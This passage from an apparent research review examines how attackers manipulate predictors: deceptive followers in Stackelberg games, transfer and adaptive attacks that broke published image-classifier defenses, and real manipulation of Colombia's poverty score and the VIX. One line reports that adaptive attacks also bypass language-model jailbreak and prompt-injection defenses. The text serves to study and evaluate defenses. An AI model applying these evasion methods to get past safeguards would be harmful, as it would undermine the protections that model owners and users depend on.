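The defender in the 2017 game cannot use this defense because it cannot retrain its model. It could use the inferred attacker to choose an inspection, but Choi and colleagues did not test that, and the utility example shows how it could go wrong. A utility that wrongly concluded its attacker had little control over southern data would expect to lose 0.25 if it inspected the northern report, when it could lose 1.

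SHERLOC also needs the true inputs, because the defender calculates a perturbation by subtracting the true input from the one it received. But Choi and colleagues write that a defender reliably knows only the input its model receives. An insurer could investigate past applications to get the true inputs, but it would still learn nothing about how applicants would falsify an answer that it always verifies, since they have no reason to try.

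The fitting problem also assumes that one attacker, or several identical ones, made all the attacks. This may be true of a trader who distorts the same price series every week, but an insurer sees most applicants only once. If the insurer pooled their lies, it would fit one attacker model to people with different aims.

The defender must also know the form of the attacker's problem. In the linear version, the attacker does not care whether she pushes a prediction up or down, which does not describe an applicant who wants a low premium. She also has no target and no effort function. The method allows other forms, but the defender has to choose one before fitting it.

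In the 2017 game, the attacker knows the model and the defender knows the attacker's limits, so the defender is uncertain only about the attacker's aims. Suppose the utility is in this position when it sees the attack on the northern report. It can conclude that the attacker gives the north at least as much weight as the south. This doesn't help it decide what to inspect, because any attacker who cares about the south at all will falsify the southern report in full once the utility inspects the northern one. In this case the utility loses nothing by preparing for the worst-case attacker.

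### Attackers who expect to be studied

An attacker who knows the defender is studying her may change her behavior to mislead it. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and publishes the probability of patrolling each. One type of poacher gains 3 from the first area and 1/3 from the second if the area is unguarded. Another type gains 1 from either unguarded area. Both types lose 1 if they meet the ranger. The ranger gains 1 for stopping a poacher in the first area and 0.99 for stopping one in the second, and loses 1 for failing to stop a poacher.

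Against the first type of poacher, the ranger should patrol the first area 75% of the time, which gives the poacher an average of 0 and the ranger 0.5. Against the second type, the ranger should split his time equally, which gives him an average of 0. A poacher of the first type therefore does better by acting like the second, because the ranger then splits his time equally. This raises the poacher's average from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 0.5 to 0.

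The ranger can prevent this by patrolling the first area slightly more than half the time whenever he thinks he faces the second type. Real poachers of that type will then choose the second area, which lowers the ranger's average score by about 0.005. An impostor would have to go there too, and she would lose a third of a point on average, so she would no longer gain by pretending.

The same trick works in the price example. The first attacker in the earlier comparison wants a forecast of 5 and 3.5 and finds Thursday's price very hard to alter, so she can do almost nothing if the forecaster inspects Wednesday. Suppose he does this for one trial forecast and later learns how she altered Thursday's price. If she raises it by a full unit, she looks like the attacker who wants 5.5 and 3.25, and he will inspect Thursday from then on. Her loss on the trial is about 97 higher than if she had behaved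 normally, but her loss on every similar forecast afterwards is 3.14 lower, so her total loss is lower after 31 of them. He will not detect the deception later, because both attackers lower Wednesday's price by one unit when he inspects Thursday.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study games in which a defender divides guards among targets. They prove that an attacker who can imitate any type always has an optimal deception that leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without studying her. Under mild conditions, she can induce this strategy by pretending that her gains equal the defender's losses. In one example, she values one target three times as much as another but pretends to value them equally, which doubles her average gain from 0.75 to 1.5 and the defender's average loss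 from 0.25 to 0.5.

In their simulations of random games, the defender lost very little by ignoring this kind of deception, except when they made sure the possible types included a purely hostile attacker. The defender then lost much more, because other attackers could imitate the hostile one. The remedy, as for the ranger, is to commit in advance to a policy under which attackers gain nothing by imitation.

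Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower can quickly compute the best, or nearly the best, false payoffs to imitate in any Stackelberg game where both sides have finitely many actions. They also show that false responses cannot push the leader below its maximin payoff, which it can guarantee without learning. Within that limit, deception can still take away everything a defender hoped to gain by learning.

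How much an attacker can mislead the defender depends on how far she can depart from her natural behavior. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who estimates a follower's type from noisy observations over T rounds. If the follower never manipulates her actions, the leader can keep total regret growing only as fast as log T. Once the follower's manipulation budget exceeds log T, regret grows in proportion to the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the leader's average regret per round never shrinks to zero. The proof relies on the fact that when a leader can accurately tell two similar followers apart, one of them has a reason to imitate the other. Güçlü and colleagues also construct a case in which a small amount of manipulation accidentally helps the leader by offsetting a bias in the leader's estimates.

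Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, are more optimistic. They start from a known pricing result, that a seller facing a patient, strategic buyer cannot earn more by learning than by charging the same well-chosen price every round. They prove that this is unusual, because in randomly generated games the probability that a leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower anticipates everything the leader will do. But their leader knows the probability of each type and wants a high average payoff. Comparing their results with earlier work, they conclude that learning generally doesn't help a leader who wants the best worst-case payoff, as the defender in the 2017 game does.

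## Image-classifier experiments on hiding a defense

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much the owner of an image classifier gains by hiding whether it is defended against altered images. Disclosing this raised the classifier's error rate by at most about one percentage point. Researchers studying particular defenses have found far larger gaps between a defense's performance against attackers who know little about it and its performance against attackers who have studied it.

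### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can calculate its *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. She changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Without the parameters, she can do the same with a surrogate model and then submit the altered image to the real classifier, hoping that it makes the same mistake. She only has to submit the image once, so a limit on the number of queries doesn't stop her.

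Fenaux and colleagues tried nine attacks of this kind on 181 classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the 181 were ordinary classifiers, and the rest were "defended" models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attack. One common defense is *adversarial training*, in which the owner trains the model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly.

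Fenaux and colleagues ran the attacks on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in 1,000 classes). The attacker could change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, averaged over all nine targets. These figures come from the published summary of the work.

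| Images | Target | Error without attack | Added using undefended surrogate | Added using defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 1.7 | 4.0 |

On average, attacks did more harm when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports the same pattern: defended surrogates raised the success of attacks on defended models by an average of 6.42 percentage points, but lowered it on an undefended model. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes some of the weak spots found in ordinary models. If so, an attack prepared on an ordinary model targets weak spots that a defended model no longer has, while one prepared on a defended model has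 to find those that remain. This fits an earlier finding in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) that attacks succeed more often when the surrogate resembles the target.

The pattern has exceptions. The two weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the attacker used an undefended surrogate. Another attack, LGV, raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 models to 92% even with a defended surrogate. LGV retrains its surrogate first, and Fenaux and colleagues think this may remove the surrogate's defenses.

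The strength of the surrogate's defense seemed to have little effect on an attack's success. The researchers picked ten defended models, ranging from the weakest to the strongest, and used each as a surrogate for attacking the rest. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's strength and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. But a test with only ten models could easily miss a moderate effect.

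### One game in full

Fenaux and colleagues turned these measurements into games. The defender deploys an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker prepares her attack on an undefended or a defended surrogate. Her payoff is the target's error rate, including mistakes it would have made without an attack. The defender wants this number to be as low as possible, so the game is zero-sum. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, on ImageNet:

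| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender discloses its choice, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The resulting error rate is 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender chooses a defended model.

If neither side sees the other's choice, the defender can randomize. Suppose it uses an undefended model with probability q. The expected error rate is then

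undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The defender does best by making these equal, at 36.07% each, which requires q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%. By a similar calculation, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time. Disclosure therefore leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off.

In this comparison, a defender who discloses can make only a pure commitment. Fenaux and colleagues say so, but they omit this restriction from their conclusion that transparency harms security. A defender could instead publish the probability of choosing each defense and hide which one it chose. Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker gains nothing from knowing these probabilities. The table gives the attacker's best result for each kind of disclosure, calculated from the same four payoffs.

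| What the defender discloses | Error rate |
|---|---|
| That it uses an undefended model | 58.16% |
| That it uses a defended model | 36.41% |
| Odds of 21.5% for an undefended model, but not the draw | 36.07% |
| The same odds and each draw | 41.09% |
| Nothing, while using the same odds | 36.07% |

The harm from disclosure thus comes entirely from revealing which model was drawn. To avoid it, an owner would have to run both models, choose between them at random for each image, and prevent attackers from retrying. An attacker who could submit the same image ten times would have a 91% chance of reaching the undefended model at least once.

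An owner who always uses a defended model without disclosing it can't rely on secrecy, because an attacker who correctly guesses that the model is defended still gets 36.41%. An attacker who assumes the model is undefended gets only 30.01%, so the owner could gain as much as 6.4 points from her mistake. The mistake is plausible because researchers have usually tested such attacks with undefended surrogates only.

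### How large the cost is, and where it comes from

Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by amounts ranging from 0.02 points for the CDTP attack on ImageNet to 1.04 points for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the other seven, each side's best strategy was a single choice, so the defender had no random choice to hide. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, for example, a defended model has a lower error rate than an undefended one whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to randomize.

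A real attacker can also choose among the attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, the defender lost nothing by disclosing its defense on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.18 points by doing so on ImageNet.

These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. They also depend on which surrogate the attacker uses. In the ImageNet game above, which used a surrogate of medium strength, the defender loses 0.34 points by disclosing the defense. The loss is 0.53 points with the weakest defended surrogate in the paper's table and 0.41 with the strongest.

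The defender gains by randomizing mainly because undefended models make fewer ordinary mistakes. If we count only the errors that the attack adds, VNI-FGSM on ImageNet adds fewer to a defended model than to an undefended one with either surrogate (1.67 points against 33.94, and 8.07 against 10.62). The defender should then always use a defended model, and loses nothing from disclosure. If we recalculate all 18 games this way, the largest loss from disclosure is 0.27 points and no other exceeds 0.05. The original payoffs are reasonable, since a defender choosing between models has to consider ordinary accuracy, but secrecy here mostly lets the defender use a more accurate, less secure model some of the time.

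The payoffs also assume that someone attacks every image. Without an attack, the average ImageNet error is 24.22% for undefended models and 28.34% for defended ones. If an owner discloses its choice and attackers use VNI-FGSM matched to that choice, a defended model makes fewer errors than an undefended one only when the attackers alter more than about 16% of the images. For many owners, whether to defend probably matters more than whether to disclose that choice.

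The choice of surrogate had a much larger effect on how strong the defenses appeared. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack prepared on an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best one prepared on a defended surrogate added 17.19. On ImageNet, the best attacks added 3.67 and 8.15 points, respectively. For VNI-FGSM alone on ImageNet, the added error rose from 1.67 to 8.07 points, or about 4.8 times, although the paper gives the ratio as 3.86. An owner that tested its defense only with undefended surrogates would therefore greatly underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do.

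### Defenses that failed when attackers adapted

An attacker who knows the whole defense can design an attack specifically for it, as well as pick a better surrogate. In such an *adaptive attack*, she moves after the defender has fully specified its defense, so she is the follower in a Stackelberg game. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) designed adaptive attacks for nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had all claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the model. The attacks broke six of the defenses completely and one partly.

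All seven defenses made the gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations. Some included a step whose output changes in jumps, such as rounding each color to a few levels, which made the gradient zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran these defenses as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Other defenses randomly altered each image before classifying it, so the gradient varied between runs. For these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many runs.

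One of the random defenses resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers tested attacks on a few fixed random patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over patterns, even when they counted only attacks that fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

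Their attacker knew the probability of each random choice but not which one was drawn. Hiding the draw gave no protection because the same perturbation worked for almost every draw. In the ImageNet game, hiding it helps a little because a perturbation that works well on undefended models works badly on defended ones. Randomizing between defenses therefore helps only to the extent that they require different attacks. Fenaux and colleagues similarly suggest that owners combine defenses so that an attack on one does not work on the others.

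A weak test can also lead a designer to build a worse model. One of the nine defenses converted each color value into a list of zeros and ones and trained the model on attacked versions of these lists. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

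Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. One is that an attacker without the model's parameters does more damage than an attacker with them, as happened with the TimeMoE forecasting model. Another is that an attacker who can change the image without limit sometimes fails.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of designers who tested their defenses with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them. In most cases, the defended model did no better under attack than one without the defense. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than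 at random, but they did not drop any that withstood their attacks. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attack worked, and those of the thirteenth did not respond.

By 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*.

### Recent evaluations

The same thing has kept happening with newer defenses. The table gives the accuracy of three defenses that researchers recently re-examined, under attacks on CIFAR-10 that change colors by at most 8/255.

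| Defense | Earlier test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Combining noisy copies at several resolutions | 62% | 11% |
| Extra "dummy" classes | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 70.64% | 42.75% |

The first defense makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the rule for combining predictions hid the gradient. They replaced the rule with a simple average, prepared their attack on this modified copy, and then used it against the real defense. This step alone reduced accuracy from 54% to 33%. The modified copy served as a very good surrogate because they built it from the target's own code and parameters. An earlier version of their report overstated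 the damage because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the agreed limit. The designer of the defense found the bug, and the researchers corrected it.

The second defense gives the classifier twice as many classes as it needs. Each real class, such as "cat", has a dummy class, and the designers train the model to put attacked cat images into the dummy class for "cat". If the model chooses that dummy class, the defense reports "cat". Standard attacks are designed only to move an image out of its true class, so they tend to move it into the dummy class, and the defense still reports the correct answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that pushes images away from both classes at once, which halved the defense's measured accuracy.

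The third defense matters most to the owner of a fixed predictor because it doesn't require retraining. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, adds noise to each image and then removes it in many small steps, which ideally also removes the attacker's perturbation, before the image goes to the classifier. Calculating the exact gradient through all these steps normally takes huge amounts of memory, so the defense's designers used an approximation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) calculated the exact gradient with less memory by storing only the image at each step and recalculating the rest as needed. Accuracy under this attack was 42.75%, compared with 70.64% under the attack in the original paper. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate test in which accuracy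 was 45.83%, so the lower figure does not depend on one team's method.

Random defenses also make it easy to exaggerate an attack if researchers count it as successful the first time it fools the classifier, since that may happen by chance. Du and colleagues therefore saved the altered images and ran each one through the defense 50 times.

Purification still helps, since Athalye and colleagues could reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero under the same limit. Adversarial training has also held up. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests. But it reduces accuracy on unperturbed images, and a model trained to resist one kind of perturbation may not resist another. The owner of a fixed predictor also has to decide whether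 to use adversarial training before publishing the model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### How much access to assume

Fenaux and colleagues argue that attacks requiring full access to a model are unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard their models' parameters closely. They add that query limits can stop most attackers who learn from a classifier's answers. They therefore consider attacks prepared on surrogate models the most realistic threat.

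Athalye and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in 2018. They accepted that an owner may keep some things secret, but thought a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method, and submit queries. They also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defense that only slows an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust. They did not require that the attacker know the parameters, so the disagreement is mainly about queries and how much the attacker knows about the defense.

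If the owner has published the predictor, as in the 2017 game, secrecy doesn't help because the attacker already has the parameters. If the owner has not published it, secrecy is more likely to help, and hiding the parameters may help much more than hiding whether the model is defended. The best surrogate attack left defended CIFAR-10 models with an average accuracy of about 71%, whereas an attack with full access reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues tested to 47%. The comparison is rough because the models differed, and the advantage of hiding the parameters lasts only until someone obtains or reconstructs them.

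Even an owner that keeps its model secret has good reason to test it against an attacker with full access, since a defense that withstands this attacker also withstands anyone who knows less. As with the neural forecasters, such tests give only a lower bound on the possible damage, but they have uncovered errors far larger than the measured increase in error from disclosure. In the original test of diffusion purification, the classifier got 29% of attacked images wrong, but an attacker with full access could make it get 57% wrong. By comparison, hiding whether a model was defended reduced the equilibrium error rate by at most 1.04 points in the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues.

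## Evidence from published scoring rules and deployed systems

The follower in the 2017 game learns the rule, alters the inputs that count most, and stops when a further change would leave her worse off. In simulations and benchmarks, researchers program the follower to do this. Evidence of what people do comes mainly from an experiment in Kenya that paid participants by formula, a poverty score in Colombia whose formula local officials learned in the late 1990s, and a US stock-market index that anyone can calculate.

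### Paying people to change their behavior

Some lenders in Kenya choose borrowers by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how people respond to such a rule. They built an app that recorded when participants made calls, sent texts and used other apps, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid small cash rewards instead.

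In some weeks, the app asked for no change in behavior, which gave the researchers a baseline. In others, it paid a randomly chosen rate for a single behavior, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. These weeks let the researchers estimate the cost of changing each behavior. They assumed that a person who changes a behavior by Δ from its normal weekly level bears a cost of ½cΔ², where c varies between behaviors. If the app pays β cents per action, the person gains βΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest at

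Δ = β/c

At that point, one more action would take as much effort as the payment is worth. The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls, so a payment of 1 cent per action should bring about 29 extra texts but fewer than two extra calls. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), an appendix to a later version of the study, gives slightly different estimates for a longer list of behaviors. The estimate of c for receiving a call is more than twice that for making one, presumably because somebody else has to place the call. For time spent near the research center, the estimate exceeds 180 billion, which means that people hardly responded to the payment.

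People made larger changes to inputs that were easier to change. This doesn't show that they chose the best amount of change, because the researchers assumed they did when calculating how hard each input was to change.

Predicting how people respond to a rule that combines several behaviors is a better test of these cost estimates. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had high incomes. An ordinary rule, fitted to the baseline weeks, used three behaviors. The table compares the change implied by the cost estimates, β/c, with the average changes in the experiment. The ± figures are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.

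| Behavior | Payment per action (cents) | Implied change | Change with rule hidden | Change with rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.1 | −6.6 ± 9.9 | +11.8 ± 9.1 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | +14.4 ± 16.4 | −15.7 ± 15.0 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.7 | +12.0 ± 20.6 | −11.9 ± 18.8 |

When the rule was hidden, people on average made fewer calls and sent more texts, both of which lowered their pay. When they could see the rule, they changed both behaviors in the direction that raised their pay. These changes are consistent with the cost estimates, but none is as large as two standard errors, so they are also consistent with no response. There is much stronger evidence that people respond to a payment for one behavior. For example, they sent about 25 more texts for each extra cent paid per text, an effect too large to attribute to chance.

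### What disclosure cost in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a "robust" rule that takes the estimated costs into account. It cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 cents to 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate. They assigned each participant one of the two rules and either hid it or disclosed it. Participants who saw their rule got a description in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

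The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what a participant would receive under each rule and what they should have received given their true characteristics. The last two columns combine rules for income, intelligence-test scores and overall phone activity.

| Rule | Income, hidden | Income, disclosed | All three, hidden | All three, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.24 | $3.87 | $4.00 | $4.93 |
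| Robust | $3.23 | $3.66 | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23% across the three outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by no more than about 8%, but they compare the hidden ordinary rule with the disclosed robust one. For an owner who already used the robust rule, disclosure would raise the error by 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31.

The average changes in behavior are too small to explain these increases. At the ordinary rule's rates, the changes after the income rule was disclosed were worth about 13 cents a week per person. If everyone's pay had shifted by that amount, the error could have risen by at most 13 cents, but it rose by 63. The rest must come from people who changed much more or less than the average, or from chance differences between the groups. Chance is a serious possibility because the comparison uses only 85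 weekly records with the rule hidden and 91 with it disclosed.

Two features of the design probably made disclosure look more harmful than it usually is. At enrollment, the researchers discussed with participants how to change each type of behavior. They also chose outcomes for which the ordinary and robust rules differed, and acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that this choice favors rules sensitive to manipulation. But the stakes were low, and participants had only a week to respond to each challenge. A borrower with more to gain might find easier ways to change the same inputs.

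The experiment also suggests how well a defender could guess people's costs without measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked online workers and experts how much people would change each behavior for a given payment. The answers implied a cost of 3.8 for sending texts, about a hundred times the measured figure. In their model, a rule based on these guesses still captured about four-fifths of the robust rule's advantage for income, but had no advantage for intelligence. The researchers did not test this rule on participants. If the calculation is right, a defender who chooses weights may benefit from cost estimates even if their size is badly wrong.

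### A pile of scores at the cutoff

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring households from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who should receive benefits, mainly subsidized health insurance. An urban family qualified with a score of 47 or less. Municipalities sent interviewers to ask about housing, utilities, education, income and family members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. It kept the same formula until 2003, so officials had several years to exploit a fixed predictor they understood.

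Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for signs of such manipulation in the records of about 18 million people. Suppose that 1,000 families have each score from 44 to 51, and the cutoff is 47. If officials move half of the families above the cutoff to scores spread evenly from 44 to 47, 1,500 families will have a score of 47 and only 500 a score of 48. Economists call this excess of families just below the cutoff *bunching*. A recession might also lower many families' scores, but it would shift the whole distribution gradually and leave no sudden drop between 47 and 48.

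From 1994 to 1997, the drop at the cutoff was close to zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, measured roughly in percentage points of interviews per point of score, and grew to 1.68 by 2001. Camacho and Conover found no drop when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits. They also checked whether the formula itself produces more scores just below the cutoff of 47, and found that the scores from its about 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't bunch there. Municipalities also did not interview noticeably poorer neighborhoods in later years.

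The timing suggests that officials manipulated scores because they had learned the formula. But the government released the formula nationally, so there is no comparison group of officials who didn't know it. The public was also learning at about the same time that eligibility depended on the score. Many people had earlier thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and before the 1997 elections some local politicians arranged more interviews than usual. These politicians were responding to what voters believed about the rule, and they changed tactics when voters learned how it worked.

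Camacho and Conover also found that manipulation varied with its benefits and risks. In the six months before mayoral elections, the drop at the cutoff was larger in municipalities with closer contests, where an extra vote mattered more. They found no such relation in the preceding six months or in the same months of the year before. The drop was slightly smaller in places with more community organizations or higher newspaper circulation, where officials were probably more likely to be exposed. These are correlations between places that also differ in other ways, and the main election result uses only 132 observations.

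Bunching also misses some manipulation. In one municipality, interviewers supposedly visited about 45,000 people in different neighborhoods on a single day, and all scored 31. Because 31 is far below the cutoff of 47, these people don't add to the bunching there. Camacho and Conover found them by searching for families with nearly identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents in the 1993 household survey. From the whole score distribution, they roughly estimate that officials lowered the scores of about three million people, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified.

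### Who can alter the data

The Colombian case shows how a designer can underestimate what an attacker is able to change. A designer who thought only of families lying to interviewers might have assumed a small feasible set, because interviewers could see the house and ask for identity papers and birth certificates. But an official with access to the records could enter any answers. The central government supplied both the questionnaire and the scoring program, but these safeguards did not prevent the tampering. Most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever altered the scores usually did it by changing the answers. Checking only the program's arithmetic would therefore have found little wrong.

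Families can still shift a score on their own when nobody checks their answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey.

For its second census, which began in 2003, the Colombian government kept the new formula secret. A study by Bottia and colleagues, cited by Camacho and Conover, still found manipulation by individuals in that census. Under a later version of the system, the government checks reported answers against 34 public and private databases, according to the Colombian digital-rights group Karisma. These checks resemble the inspections in the 2017 model. They should also restrict municipal officials more than a secret formula does, because an official who invents a family's income usually can't alter a bank's or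 tax office's record of it.

People may also learn how inspections work. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak studied the enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile and found, according to Björkegren and colleagues, that vendors can learn from increased enforcement how inspectors choose whom to check, which helps them get around the ban.

### Trading to move a published index

The VIX measures how much investors expect the US stock market to fluctuate, and is calculated from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Traders can buy contracts on the VIX, which pay out at expiry based on a settlement value calculated from option prices set in a special auction. Newswise's *Study Uncovers Large Scale Volatility Index VIX Manipulation* explains how a trader with a large position in expiring VIX contracts could buy S&P 500 options in the auction to influence the settlement value, and make more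 on the contracts than the options cost.

The VIX formula is public, so a manipulator can work out which option prices are most worth moving. Apart from a small correction, the square of the VIX is a weighted sum of option prices, with weights proportional to ΔK/K². K is the level of the S&P 500 at which the option begins to pay, and ΔK is the gap between neighboring options. If the gaps are equal, an option with K = 1,000 has four times the weight of one with K = 2,000.

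Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading volume jumps at settlement, but only in options that enter the formula. The jumps are larger for options with more influence on the result. We would expect this pattern from a follower who had studied the rule.

However, an innocent trader might buy the same options. Cboe, the exchange that runs the index, denies that the trading shows manipulation. BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports Cboe's argument that traders are replacing their expiring VIX contracts with options. A trader who wanted to keep the same exposure would need the options in the formula, in roughly the proportions it gives them. Griffin and Shams considered this explanation and the possibility that traders gather at settlement because trading partners are easy to find then. They examined differences between types of option, the number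 of contracts outstanding around settlement, and a similar European index that settles differently. They concluded that the evidence fits manipulation but not the innocent explanations.

This is weaker evidence than the Colombian data, because volume doesn't show why anyone traded. Settling the question would require records that match each auction order with the same trader's VIX contracts. If the study's interpretation is right, it supports the assumption that people concentrate on the inputs that matter. The study provides little evidence of how far a manipulator could push the index.

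Verifying the inputs would not stop this kind of manipulation. A database check can catch a false answer entered by a Colombian official, but a manipulated option price is a real price at which people traded, and the Kenyan participants really did send the extra texts. Inspections like those in the 2017 model work against false reports, but when people change the thing being measured, the defender has to make the change harder or give the input less weight.

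Prediction markets may now give people a reason to manipulate many other public numbers. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, an article by the bot-detection company Castle, describes suspicions about Spotify streams in June 2026 and a bet on a prediction market. Castle says there is no public proof of a connection, so this is not a documented attack. It still illustrates why a defender may not know the attacker's target. A streaming service can see its play counts but may not know who has bet on them or which way.

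### How far real attackers optimize

The worst-case attacker in the 2017 model finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Security researchers have looked for real attackers who do something similar. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), a collaboration between industry and academia, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

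*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to programs that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a program's gradients or ask it to classify their test traffic. They also can't freely change one traffic feature, because the features depend on one another. The paper therefore considers simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attacks. It relies on the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm the argument.

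The absence of known cases is also hard to interpret. A company may never notice a successful attack, and if it does, it may not be able to tell from the altered input how the attacker found it. Most of these systems are secret, unlike the predictor in the 2017 game. If a linear rule is simple and public, an attacker can optimize against it without any technical skill, because the weights are the gradient and nobody has to compute it. The Kenyan participants could read their weights in a sentence, such as a payment of 5 shillings for every 10 calls.

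Even so, the Colombian officials manipulated scores much less carefully than they could have. In eight municipalities, 14,354 families had scores of exactly zero, which is very unlikely by chance. Four others recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. A careful manipulator would have left much less evidence by varying the answers and keeping each score close to 47. These officials seem to have found a method that worked and repeated it, perhaps because they didn't expect anyone to check.

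How much such carelessness protects a defender depends on the type of rule. A family with a false score of 31 got the same insurance as one with a false score of 47, so careless manipulation did as much damage as careful manipulation would have. When the prediction is a number, as in Kenya, people who don't know the rule may move it only slightly or in the wrong direction, so the actual loss is more likely to be well below the worst-case bound.
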